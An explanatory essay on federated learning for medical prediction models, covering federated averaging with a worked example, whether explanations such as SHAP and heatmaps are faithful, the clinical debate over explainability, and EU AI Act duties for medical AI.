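# Explaining the Predictions of Federated Medical AI Models

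## How hospitals train a model together and what counts as an explanation

Federated learning lets several institutions train one prediction model without pooling their data. Each hospital trains the model locally on its own patient records and shares only the updated model parameters. This is useful in medicine because, as *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning* (Boutros, 2026) points out, a disease may affect many patients whose records are spread across health systems that cannot easily combine them. Explainable AI methods show people why a model produced a particular output, and a doctor who works with a federated model may need such explanations.

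A clinician on a surgical ward might see a high risk score for kidney injury beside an 80-year-old patient's name, produced by a model that four hospitals trained together, and the patient's daughter might ask why the score is so high. *Multicenter Privacy‐Preserving Federated Models for Predicting Postoperative Delirium and Acute Kidney Injury* describes similar models, trained on data from older surgical patients at four centres, although the study simulated the federation by splitting existing data by centre. *Interpretable machine learning models for predicting perioperative myocardial injury in non-cardiac surgery* describes a system for predicting heart injury around surgery that is designed to send clinicians the score and its explanation together. Its use in routine care is planned but has not begun.

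What the clinician can truthfully answer depends on what kind of model it is, and on what the four hospitals did to produce it.

### One round of federated averaging

The usual training procedure is federated averaging, which McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, devised at Google for mobile phones. A model in this setting is a list of numbers, its weights, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors. A central server coordinates the sites (the hospitals taking part), and a round goes like this:

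1. The server sends the current weights to the sites. With thousands of phones it picks a random selection; a handful of hospitals can all take part.
2. Each site goes on training from those weights, making one or more passes through its own patients' records.
3. Each site sends its new weights back. The records stay where they are.
4. The server averages the returned weights, counting each site in proportion to its number of patients, and the average becomes the starting point of the next round.

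In symbols, step 4 is

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

where $K$ is the number of sites, $n_k$ the number of patients at site $k$, $n$ the total over all sites, and $w_{t+1}^{k}$ the weights that site $k$ sends back.

Suppose two hospitals train a very simple model, a score that adds up age in years and creatinine (a blood marker that rises when the kidneys fail, here in milligrams per decilitre), each multiplied by a weight. Hospital A has 1,000 patients and arrives at weights of 0.02 for age and 0.8 for creatinine. Hospital B has 3,000 patients and arrives at 0.04 and 0.4. Hospital A therefore counts for a quarter and hospital B for three quarters:

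- age: 0.25 × 0.02 + 0.75 × 0.04 = 0.035
- creatinine: 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.5

| | Patients | Weight for age | Weight for creatinine | Years of age that count as much as one unit of creatinine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.8 | 40 |
| Hospital B | 3,000 | 0.04 | 0.4 | 10 |
| Joint model | 4,000 | 0.035 | 0.5 | about 14 |

The last column matters for the daughter's question. In hospital A's own model, creatinine has a much larger weight than age. In the joint model, their relative weights are close to hospital B's, so a clinician at A who explains a score from the joint model will give reasons that mostly reflect B's patients.

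Sites are weighted by patient numbers because the average error over all patients equals the patient-weighted average of the errors at each site. McMahan and colleagues show that if every site takes one corrective step using all its records, the weighted average of the results is exactly what a pooled model (one trained on all the data in one place) would have reached in one step. Federated averaging reduces communication by letting the sites take many steps between exchanges, but the result then no longer exactly matches the pooled model.

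Some researchers drop the weighting and give each hospital an equal vote. *Federated learning for cardiovascular disease prediction* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study by Linardos and colleagues that did this with four simulated centres when training a model to diagnose a heart muscle disease from MRI scans. The equal vote raised the AUC from 0.731 to 0.768. (The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it; 0.5 is no better than guessing.) The averaging method also changes the model's reasons. In the example above, an equal vote would give weights of 0.03 for age and 0.6 for creatinine, so one unit of creatinine would count as much as 20 years of age.

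Averaging makes intuitive sense for a score like this one, since the weight for age means the same thing at both hospitals. The weights inside a neural network have no such predefined meanings. McMahan and colleagues trained two small networks to recognise handwritten digits, each on its own 600 examples. The average of the two networks performed badly when they started from different random weights, but it beat both of them on the full training set when they started from the same random weights. This is why the server begins every round by sending out one common model.

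The nearest real counterpart to the two-hospital example is *Performance of federated learning-based models in the Dutch TAVI population* (Yordanov, Ravelli and colleagues, 2024), which predicted death within 30 days for 16,661 patients from all 16 Dutch hospitals that replace heart valves through a catheter. It used logistic regression, a weighted sum like the one above with a final step that turns the sum into a probability. Federated averaging reached an AUC of 0.67, against 0.68 for the pooled model and 0.65 for models that each hospital trained alone. The researchers simulated the federation on registry data. In their setup, patient records stay in each hospital during the averaging, but the hospitals share outcomes and predictions in a last step that corrects the probabilities.

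### How the data divide between hospitals

In the Dutch study, every hospital recorded the same variables about different patients, which is called horizontal federation. In vertical federation, the sites hold different variables about the same patients. For example, one institution might have the blood tests and another the scans. The sites must first work out which records belong to the same person without showing each other those records, and no single site has all the inputs to a prediction. Li and colleagues describe a two-party example using recordings of heart sounds, in which only one party held the diagnoses.

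Horizontal federation is more common than vertical federation. Tunduny and Shibwabo (2026), in *Explainable AI Approaches in Federated Learning*, found that 65 per cent of 26 studies combining federated learning with explanations used horizontal federation and 31 per cent used vertical federation. Only one of the seven health studies was vertical. Most of what researchers know about explaining federated medical models therefore concerns hospitals that measure the same things.

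Hospitals that train a model together rarely have the same sort of patients. Statisticians call data IID (independent and identically distributed) when every site's records look like a random draw from one common population, and non-IID when they do not. In the Dutch registry, 30-day mortality ranged from 1.2 per cent at one hospital to 5.8 per cent at another. Brain scans bring further differences, including scanner manufacturer, field strength, imaging protocol and how people mark the tumours, according to *A paradigm shift toward explainable and federated intelligence for brain tumor MRI*.

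Jackson, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Learning Performance Depends on Site Variation in Global HIV Data Consortia*, measured how differences between sites affect federated learning. They simulated a federation of six HIV clinics in five countries, with 22,234 patients. Haiti had 13,456 of them and the smallest site, in Honduras, had 283. Under the averaging formula, Haiti would carry about 61 per cent of the weight and the Honduran site just over 1 per cent. HIV is also several times more common in Haiti than in the other countries, and the clinics there have fewer treatment resources. Haiti gained almost nothing from joining, while the smaller sites gained a good deal. To separate the effect of size from that of other differences, Jackson and colleagues then divided the Brazilian data into artificial sites and made these increasingly different from each other. Federated models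 got worse as the sites diverged, and when the sites were very different, models that each site trained alone did better.

Besides accuracy problems, federated training makes it hard to find out why a model relies heavily on one variable, because nobody in the federation can look at all the patients the model learned from. This is known as federation opacity.

### Readable models and explanations after the fact

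A clinician using a score based on age and creatinine can explain a prediction to a patient's daughter from the model itself, by telling her how much each of her mother's values added. Lopez-Ramos, Leiser and colleagues (2024), in *Interplay between Federated Learning and Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, call a model interpretable if its intended user can follow its decisions without any further computation, and give regression models and decision trees as examples. Users can't follow a neural network with a million weights this way, so researchers use post-hoc explanations, which are separate computations run on the finished model to approximate what drove its output. Of the 37 studies that Lopez-Ramos and colleagues reviewed, about 65 per cent used post-hoc methods and 35 per cent used interpretable models.

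Interpretability is a matter of degree, and joint training can reduce it. In the Dutch study, federated averaging produced a single list of 20 weighted variables. Yordanov and colleagues also tried an ensemble, which keeps each hospital's model unchanged and averages the predictions. The ensemble was about as accurate, but to understand its predictions a clinician would have to read every hospital's model, and the models do not all use the same variables. Even a single list of 20 variables is a lot to keep in mind at once. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, puts the human limit at around seven items and favours much sparser models where the data allow.

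Explaining a whole model is different from explaining one of its predictions. The joint model's weights, 0.035 for age and 0.5 for creatinine, are the same for every patient. Individual predictions can be explained by comparison with a reference patient aged 65 with a creatinine of 1.0. For an 80-year-old with a creatinine of 1.1, age adds 0.525 to the score and creatinine adds 0.05, so the score is higher mainly because of age. For a 66-year-old with a creatinine of 2.5, age adds 0.035 and creatinine adds 0.75, so the main reason is creatinine.

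The two most common post-hoc explanations in medicine each cover a single prediction. A SHAP value is one input's share of the difference between a patient's prediction and the average prediction for a set of reference patients, so a clinician sees a short list of factors that raise or lower the predicted risk. A heatmap, often made with Grad-CAM, colours the regions of an image that most influenced the output.

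Both describe the model. Rudin stresses this because the word "explanation" easily suggests an account of how the world works. The fact that creatinine adds 0.75 to a patient's score does not mean that lowering her creatinine would prevent her kidney injury.

### Faithful, plausible and useful

An explanation can be faithful, plausible or useful, and it can have any one of these qualities without the others. A faithful explanation reflects what the model computed, and a plausible one looks right to a person who knows the subject. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) is the standard reference for this distinction. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2026) applies it to medical images and adds usefulness, which means that the explanation helps the clinician do the task better or faster than without it. That paper was written by researchers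 at the US Food and Drug Administration but does not represent the agency's official position.

An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful. Suppose the hospitals attach a text generator to the two-variable score and train it on doctors' notes. For the 80-year-old, it writes that her creatinine is high and she takes a diuretic. A kidney specialist would find this plausible, but the score has no input for diuretics, so the drug cannot have affected it. Jacovi and Goldberg single out generators of this type as producing plausible explanations with no guarantee of faithfulness. Large language models have made the problem current again. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that their explanations can be fluent and persuasive while hiding a spurious correlation or unsupported evidence.

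Asking specialists whether an explanation looks right will not catch this. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that specialists who already understood the model would not need the explanation, so their approval measures only its plausibility. An explanation can also reproduce the model's outputs without showing how the model produced them. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts reoffending from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the American data, so a second model built on race could imitate the predictions quite well, but it would explain them by a factor that the first model never used. Lago and colleagues describe a more telling check, which is to scramble the model's weights and compute the explanation again. If a heatmap looks the same afterwards, it cannot have depended on what the model had learned.

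Rudin uses heatmaps for a photograph of a dog to show that an explanation can be faithful but useless. The heatmap of evidence for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the one for "transverse flute". Each may correctly show which part of the picture mattered, but neither explains why the answer is a dog. Similarly, a heatmap for a chest X-ray could highlight the lower left lung, which the radiologist would examine anyway, and look the same whether the model's output is pneumonia, fluid or a tumour.

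Jacovi and Goldberg also imagine the reverse case, a system whose explanations are useful but unfaithful. It highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answer. So a trial in which doctors improve does not show that the explanations were faithful. Satisfaction is separate from both usefulness and faithfulness. In *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition* (Khan, Adams and colleagues, 2026), 47 neurosurgeons rated five kinds of explanation on a five-point scale. Heatmaps scored lowest, at 3.62, and maps of the model's certainty scored highest, at 4.18. The displays were mock-ups and the surgeons made no decisions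 with them, so the ratings reflect what surgeons would like to see.

Rudin argues that a post-hoc explanation is always an approximation, and that if such explanations are wrong one time in ten, nobody can trust them, because nobody knows which ones are wrong. Rudin would have hospitals use interpretable models instead. Jacovi and Goldberg agree that post-hoc methods cannot be perfectly faithful, but they want researchers to measure how faithful each method is, including for particular groups of similar inputs. They also warn that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs checking. Researchers once described attention, a component of many neural networks, this way, and later work cast doubt on that description. The claim is trivial to check for the two-variable score, since the weights are the whole computation. Rudin's worry still matters to a clinician with one patient, because an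 average degree of faithfulness is little help unless someone can say how far it holds for similar patients.

Researchers also disagree over how much plausibility should count. *Machine learning models explanations as interpretations of evidence* argues that faithfulness is essential in biomedicine, while plausibility is important but dispensable. Lago and colleagues would test an explanation method for plausibility before faithfulness, and drop methods that fail before any clinician spends time on them. Their own example shows the risk of that order. A flawed model separates sick from healthy patients by reading patient information printed in the background of the image, and a heatmap correctly highlights the print. The heatmap would score badly on plausibility, but it is the one explanation that would alert the hospital to the fault.

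## Why clinicians ask a model for its reasons

People who call for explanations in medicine often want them to catch errors, as when a heatmap shows that a model is reading printed patient details. They also argue that doctors have to answer for their decisions and that patients have to make their own choices. Whether these reasons make explanation a requirement is unsettled. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, sorted 34 publications into supporters and opponents and found neither a consensus nor a trend over time. The debate concerns medical AI in general, and its examples come from models trained on pooled data.

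### Catching the model's errors

The fullest statement of the case for explanations comes from Amann, Blasimme and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare*. Their argument from error runs roughly like this:

1. Even a well-tested model gets some patients wrong.
2. Some of these errors are systematic. The patient differs from the patients in the training data, or the model relies on something with no medical meaning.
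3. An explanation shows which inputs drove the prediction for this patient.
4. A clinician can judge whether those inputs make medical sense, and so can tell when to overrule the model.

Both Amann and colleagues and Rudin illustrate the second step with a network trained on chest X-rays at Mount Sinai hospital in New York. It did well there but much worse elsewhere, because it had picked up on signs of the X-ray equipment that staff used for the sickest patients, such as the word "portable" on the image. Rudin thinks any explanation would have exposed this. That may be true, but the people who found the fault were researchers studying the model, and a doctor looking at a single film is in a weaker position to notice it.

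Explanations can also expose bad data. If someone types the 80-year-old's creatinine as 11 instead of 1.1, the two-variable score from the previous section rises sharply, with creatinine contributing 5 points and age about half a point. A clinician who sees that split will check the laboratory result. Amann and colleagues concede that explanations help much less with random errors, where the model makes a wrong prediction for an ordinary patient for no reason anyone could spot.

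Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, deny the fourth step. They accept that explanation methods can describe how a model behaves over many cases, but argue that for a single patient the clinician often cannot tell whether the explanation is sensible and relies on intuition. If a heatmap highlights the kidney, for example, she assumes that the model responded to the kidney itself. But the map marks only pixels, and some other feature of that patch may have influenced the output. The explanation then reassures her without good reason. Ghassemi also worries, in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, that people trust explainable systems more even when they are less accurate. Ghassemi and colleagues want rigorous validation to come first, and they oppose making explanations a condition of use.

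Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) reply in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* that this objection applies mostly to images. Unlike a single pixel, a column in a health record has a meaning of its own. If an explanation singles out a patient's body mass index and glucose, a doctor knows what these are and whether they should matter.

So part of the fourth step holds, because the doctor can now recognise an absurd reason. But a sensible reason does not show that the prediction is right. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) points out that an explanation can be perfectly faithful to a model that has made a mistake, and that nothing ensures the user will then reject the output.

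### Answering for the decision

Doctors are responsible for what happens to their patients, no matter who built the model, so they need to be able to give reasons for their decisions. A doctor who acts on a model's prediction without knowing its basis is missing one of those reasons. Amann and colleagues are most concerned about cases where a doctor and an opaque model disagree. The doctor then has no basis for deciding which to believe, and some doctors may follow the model to avoid being blamed for ignoring it.

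Rudin makes a more practical version of this argument. Doctors usually know things the model doesn't, and they have to combine that knowledge with its prediction. Suppose the 80-year-old had a scan yesterday with a contrast dye that can harm the kidneys. With the two-variable score, the clinician can see that the dye isn't included and treat the risk as higher. With an opaque model that uses hundreds of variables, she can't tell whether the dye has already raised the score, so she may count it twice or not at all.

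The usual reply is that accuracy is itself a reason to rely on a system, so a doctor can justify using a well-tested one by citing the tests. Lack and colleagues frame this in terms of the standard for judging doctors, which is what a reasonable physician would do given the tool and the evidence for it. The doctor needs to know that the output can be wrong, and preferably for which kinds of patients it is wrong more often, both of which testing shows.

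Lack and colleagues are especially wary of language models that write out steps of reasoning before they answer. These steps may not match the process that produced the answer, and a doctor who takes them for the model's reasons will wrongly believe she understands the system. They would discourage showing such text to users as an explanation. For systems that generate text, *From principles to practice* suggests instead linking each statement to a source in the patient's record so that the doctor can check it.

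I find no good answer from the accuracy side to Rudin's point about the dye.

A model's accuracy can support relying on its score alone, but it doesn't help a doctor who must combine the score with a fact she knows about the patient. A published list of the model's inputs would help somewhat, by showing whether the model already uses that fact.

### The patient's choice

A patient's consent is valid only if she understands what she is agreeing to and what the risks are. Amann and colleagues argue that when a model has shaped the recommendation, she also needs to understand how, and that a doctor using an opaque model can't tell her. They compare this with consent to an MRI scan, where the patient needs to understand the core principles and the risks but not every detail.

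At a minimum, however, they ask only that doctors be able to describe what the system takes in, what it puts out and how it learned from examples. A doctor can do that for even the most opaque neural network. At this level, the consent argument supports a plain description of the system but does not require reasons for each prediction.

Amann and colleagues also make a stronger argument about values. A system built to maximise survival may suit a patient badly if she cares more about avoiding suffering, so she needs to know what the system is designed to maximise. That is a good reason to tell patients which outcome the developers chose, but this choice is again a fact about the whole system.

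Opponents reply that consent has never required knowing how a treatment works. Blackman and Veerapen add that doctors diagnose idiopathic diseases, which have no known cause, and reach other diagnoses by ruling out the alternatives, and nobody thinks this makes consent impossible. They also argue that a doctor either has other grounds for the recommendation, which she can explain, or has none, in which case she couldn't assess the model's explanation anyway. That last claim is too strong, because a doctor with no view of her own about the best drug could still notice that the model has treated a lifelong non-smoker as a smoker.

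Some of the writers Blackman and Veerapen quote give a reason that doesn't depend on consent or on catching errors. They say that a patient who learns how a grim diagnosis was reached keeps some dignity and may find it easier to accept. The daughter probably wants something close to this when she asks about her mother's score.

### The case for tested accuracy

The philosopher Alex John London set out the main alternative in 2019, and Blackman and Veerapen treat him as the leading proponent of the opposing view. His argument starts from ordinary medicine. Doctors have prescribed lithium for decades without knowing exactly why it steadies mood. Theories of why a treatment should work have often been less reliable than trials of whether it does. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing more tissue would prevent the cancer from returning, but trials later showed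 they were wrong.

London concludes that medicine should require good evidence that a model works for a stated purpose, as it does for a drug. On this view, insisting on an interpretable model that is less accurate harms patients through more missed disease and more needless procedures.

Supporters and critics of explanation use the same example. A model for predicting death from pneumonia gave patients with asthma a lower risk than others, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care, where they did well. Supporters take this as proof that doctors must be able to see a model's reasons. London replies that the model correctly predicted who would die under usual care, which is what the data could show. It was wrong only as a guide to who needed admission, so London concludes that a model should be tested on the exact decision it will inform. That seems right, but someone first had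 to notice that predicting death under usual care differs from deciding whom to admit, and people asked about this because they saw that asthma lowered the predicted risk.

Critics have disputed the comparison with drugs. Some writers in Blackman and Veerapen's review argue that a drug's effect carries over to new hospitals better than a model's accuracy does. A system for detecting diabetic eye disease outperformed experts during development, but poor lighting at a hospital in Thailand made many images ungradable. Cinà and colleagues observe that medicine does require understanding of some tools, since only specialists may operate X-ray machines. They also argue that hospitals can both test and explain models, and that explanations may let developers discard an implausible model before paying for a trial.

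The Thai example supports testing models locally, and an explanation would not have fixed the lighting. Blackman and Veerapen make a similar point about patients unlike those in the training data. A doctor can spot the mismatch by comparing her patient with a description of those data, without an explanation of the prediction. Federation opacity makes that comparison harder.

### Whether readable models are less accurate

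London's argument is strongest where readable models perform worse. Rudin argues that they don't have to, at least for records whose columns have a clear meaning. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent on a fixed set of data. The larger gains came from reading the models, finding mistakes in the data and trying again.

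Blackman and Veerapen answer with a point about sets. Let $\mathcal{A}$ be all the models that could do a task, $\mathcal{R}$ the readable ones among them, and $L(f)$ the error of model $f$. Then

$$\min_{f \in \mathcal{R}} L(f) \;\ge\; \min_{f \in \mathcal{A}} L(f)$$

The best readable model can never beat the best model overall, but the gap between them may be zero. Hospitals also choose among models that someone has built, which may be far from the best possible.

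Rudin proposes barring companies from deploying an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable one performs equally well. A weaker proposal would require them to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task, so that a hospital could see how much accuracy, if any, it would lose by choosing one.

Sometimes a hospital would give up a lot by choosing a readable model. In *Stop comparing spells*, Mangalam and Kiyono (2026), who favour readable methods, imagine two models that predict cardiac arrest in intensive care. The readable one catches 75 per cent of arrests and the opaque one 85 per cent. They reply that researchers have invested too little in readable models, and that urgency easily becomes a standing excuse for opacity. Those points are about how research should go, and they don't help a hospital that has to choose this year. Their other reply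 is more useful to such a hospital. People can probe a model they can't read by changing one input to see whether the output changes, studying the cases it gets wrong, and checking its results for different groups of patients.

Fairness matters as well as accuracy. When hospitals ration something scarce, the people who lose out have a claim to a process they can challenge. Babic and colleagues are sceptical of requiring explanations, but according to the journalist Dave Pearson's summary, they accept that procedural fairness may justify some loss of accuracy.

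### A sepsis alert and a breast scan

Mangalam and Kiyono describe a sepsis model that flags a patient with normal vital signs and no sign of infection. They suppose it catches 80 per cent of sepsis cases and raises no alert for 85 per cent of other patients. If 40 of every 1,000 patients on the ward are developing sepsis, it will raise 32 correct alerts and 144 false ones, so about 18 per cent of its alerts are right.

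For someone who thinks like London, that is most of what the nurse or doctor needs, because an 18 per cent chance of sepsis justifies another examination and a blood test, whatever the model's reasons. But the figure covers all alerts, including those for visibly ill patients. The chance is probably lower for patients who look well, and the hospital may never have measured it for them.

An explanation can help here because the inputs have clinical meanings. If the alert is based on a breathing rate that has risen gradually overnight, the doctor should check the patient again. If it is based mostly on a medication list that resembles those of septic patients, she has some reason to discount it. But if she already believes the patient is well, she may use the explanation as an excuse to dismiss the alert. It is safer to use the explanation to decide what to check next than to decide whether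 to check the patient at all.

The Prindle Institute's *The Insufficiency of Black Box AI* describes a system from Google and Imperial College London that outperformed a single doctor at diagnosing breast cancer from mammograms and did about as well as pairs of doctors. The system did not explain which patterns it used. If a reader finds 80 of 100 cancers and the system finds 88, with 75 in common, the system has found 13 that the reader missed, and the reader has found 5 that the system missed. The system's advantage lies entirely in cases where the two disagree, so a reader who accepts its findings only when a heatmap convinces her will lose some of that advantage.

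Even Cinà and colleagues grant that explanations of single images are weak, so the case for relying on tested accuracy is strong here. In *Interpretable machine learning for genomics*, Watson and colleagues go as far as saying that doctors must use whatever produces the best outcomes on average, even if it is opaque. A sensible hospital would send disagreements to a second reader or for more imaging. It should also require tests at hospitals with different equipment, since the network at Mount Sinai would have passed any test on its own hospital's films.

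### Who is asking

*Understanding Users' Security, Privacy, and Trust Concerns in Healthcare AI Systems* (2026) quotes a Reddit user who complained that an AI system's reasoning "is not knowable in the same way as a lab test". Amann and colleagues would agree only in part, because doctors know the chemistry behind a laboratory test but nobody explains an individual result. Amann and colleagues therefore distinguish explaining how a system reaches its conclusions in general from explaining one prediction, and think that low-risk uses may need only the general explanation.

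People need different explanations depending on their role. Developers checking whether a model relies on shortcuts can use technical explanations covering thousands of cases. Patients often want to know that their doctor understands the system, and those surveyed in *Is accuracy enough?* worried that staff might not. *Re-focusing explainability in medicine* (Arbelaez Ossa, Starke and colleagues, 2022) therefore proposed minimum standards to suit the different groups involved.

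| Who is asking | What they have to decide | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician | Whether to act on this score for this patient | The inputs that moved the score, the facts it leaves out, and how often similar scores are wrong |
| Patient | Whether to accept the treatment | A plain account of what the system uses, what it predicts and how the doctor used it |
| Hospital buyer | Whether to install the system | Accuracy on the hospital's own patients, beside that of a readable model |
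| Auditor | Whether the system is fair and does its stated job | The outcome it was built to predict, results by patient group, and access for probing |
| Developer | Whether the model is right for the wrong reasons | Technical explanations across many cases, including the failures |

An explanation meant for one group can mislead another. Amann and colleagues hope that patients will use explainable systems to see how changing their treatment or habits would alter their risk. SHAP values can't show that because they describe only the model.

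Auditors can be misled too. Mangalam and Kiyono describe a widely used American system that underestimated how ill Black patients were because its developers had used the cost of care as a stand-in for the need for care. An accurate list of the inputs behind each patient's score could have looked reasonable. To find the fault, an auditor would have had to ask what the developers had chosen to predict.

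## What the law requires

Most legal duties about medical AI concern a system as a whole, including what it is for, what data went into it and how often it is wrong. Only a few rules entitle a person to the reasons for a single decision.

Two laws matter most in the European Union. The AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems by risk, with the heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, governs the use of personal data. The AI Act splits responsibility between providers and deployers. According to a summary by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name or trade mark. A deployer uses the system. A hospital that buys a kidney score is a deployer, and one that builds and uses its own is both provider and deployer.

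| Rule | Who owes it to whom | System or single decision | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 10 | Provider, answerable to regulators | System (training data) | No |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Provider to hospital | System | No |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Provider to the staff who oversee the system | Mostly system | No |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Hospital to patient | Single decision | On paper, but perhaps without effect until December 2027 |
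| GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | Hospital to patient | Single automated decision | Yes |
| US device exemption for decision support | Developer to clinician, as the price of the exemption | Single recommendation | Yes |
| US health IT certification rule | Developer of records software to its users | System | Since January 2025, with withdrawal proposed |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Organisation to the person affected | Single automated decision | Yes |

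### How a medical model becomes high-risk

An AI system can count as high-risk in two ways, according to the *Article 6* page of the AI Act Service Desk, the European Commission's help site for the Act. The first applies when the system is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and an outside body must check the product before sale. Annex I of the Act lists the product laws that count, including the EU's regulations on medical devices and diagnostic tests. Under the device regulation, software that informs diagnosis or treatment usually needs an outside check, so the kidney score and most models that read scans would be high-risk in this way.

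The second route is Annex III, a list of sensitive uses, few of them medical. As reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, the list includes emergency patient triage, health insurance pricing, and public authorities' use of AI to decide who is eligible for essential services, including healthcare.

A small difference in what a system does can determine whether it is high-risk. In an example from the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, a public authority's system that invites people to mammograms is high-risk if it also assesses whether they are eligible. A system that only identifies people who need preventive care falls outside that entry, as long as nobody uses its output for certain further purposes such as prioritising.

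A system can also fall under both routes. RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high risk systems under the AI Act* quotes the Commission's view that emergency triage systems may be medical devices. The provider of such a system follows the medical device procedure for the pre-sale check.

### What providers owe hospitals

Article 13 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that deployers can interpret the output and use it appropriately, and to supply instructions. The instructions must state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and the known circumstances that could make it dangerous or less accurate. "When appropriate", they must also report performance for particular groups of patients and give relevant information about the training data. "Where applicable", they must describe any technical means the system has of providing information relevant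 to explaining its output. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 13* page lists everything the instructions must contain.

That last item is the closest Article 13 comes to requiring SHAP values or heatmaps, and it doesn't clearly require either. A provider whose system has such a feature must describe it. Whether a provider without one has to build it depends on how much a hospital needs in order to "interpret" an output, which the article doesn't specify. For the sepsis alert in the previous section, the most useful fact for interpreting an output might be that only about 18 per cent of alerts are right. A provider can supply that figure even if nobody can interpret the network itself. Article 13 contains nothing like Rudin's proposal to bar opaque models where an interpretable one performs as well.

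According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 14* page, the provider must enable the people who supervise the system while it runs, as far as appropriate and proportionate, to understand what it can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. The article mentions interpretation tools only as an example of what to take into account. Including both the tools and the warning in the same list is sensible, given Ghassemi and colleagues' worry that a heatmap can reassure a doctor without good reason. But Article 14 doesn't require a provider to show that its explanations are faithful or that they improve anyone's decisions.

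Article 10 of the AI Act governs data and doesn't entitle anyone to an explanation. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 10* page, providers must have data management practices that cover where the data came from, how people labelled and cleaned them, what biases they may contain and what is missing. The data must be sufficiently representative for the intended purpose and, as far as that purpose requires, reflect the setting where the system will work. A combination of data sets can meet these standards even if no single one does, which helps a federation. A small clinic with 283 patients, like the Honduran site in the HIV study, therefore needn't be representative on its own, but someone still has to show that the combined data are.

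Another difficulty is that the bias check may require sensitive data such as ethnicity. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus on AI, added a new Article 4a that lets providers process such data where strictly necessary to find and correct bias. One condition is that no other party receives or gets access to the data. Federated checking fits this condition well because each hospital can compute error rates by ethnic group and share only those. The permission covers only providers and deployers, so a hospital that helps train the model but never uses it might not qualify.

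### The dates

Articles 10, 13 and 14 do not yet apply. Under the original Act, they would have applied from August 2026 for Annex III uses and from August 2027 for regulated products. The omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, including medical devices.

The main reason was that the technical standards weren't ready. European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. By October 2026, they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. Providers who follow a harmonised standard are legally presumed to comply. Without one, a provider has to work out for itself how much transparency is enough.

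The Commission must decide by 2 August 2027 where product law already gives protection equal to the Act's, and it may limit Articles 9 to 15 for those products as long as the Act's overall level of protection does not fall. Articles 10, 13 and 14 could therefore apply to medical devices in a narrower form than the current text.

Second, the high-risk rules apply to a system on the market before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. The omnibus's preamble adds that if one unit was lawfully on the market in time, later units of the same type and model are covered by the same exception. Suppose a federation releases its kidney score in 2027 and retrains it every three months with the same inputs and structure. Each retraining changes the weights, and with them the reasons for the scores, as the two-hospital example showed. The amended article does not settle whether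 new weights count as a significant design change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, which may affect many public hospitals.

### The patient's right in the AI Act

Article 86 is the only one of these articles that gives the patient a right. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page, the right applies when a deployer bases a decision on the system's output, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on the person, and the person considers those effects harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

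The EU AI Act gives people one right to an explanation, and it covers only the high-risk systems listed in Annex III. A patient could use it if her insurer priced her policy with AI, or if an emergency triage system gave her low priority. She couldn't use it to ask about an AI kidney score or a mammogram that a model had misread, because those systems are high-risk only under medical device law. The right therefore doesn't cover most medical AI.

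The range of medical systems that Article 86 covers might still change. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026) reports that the Commission's draft treats systems that infer a patient's health from heart tracings, brain recordings or gait as biometric categorisation, which is an Annex III use. If that reading survives, it would bring a large group of diagnostic systems under Article 86, apparently through a category designed for something else. The Commission published the drafts in May 2026 and took comments until 23 July, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026) carry a disclaimer that the text is still a draft for feedback.

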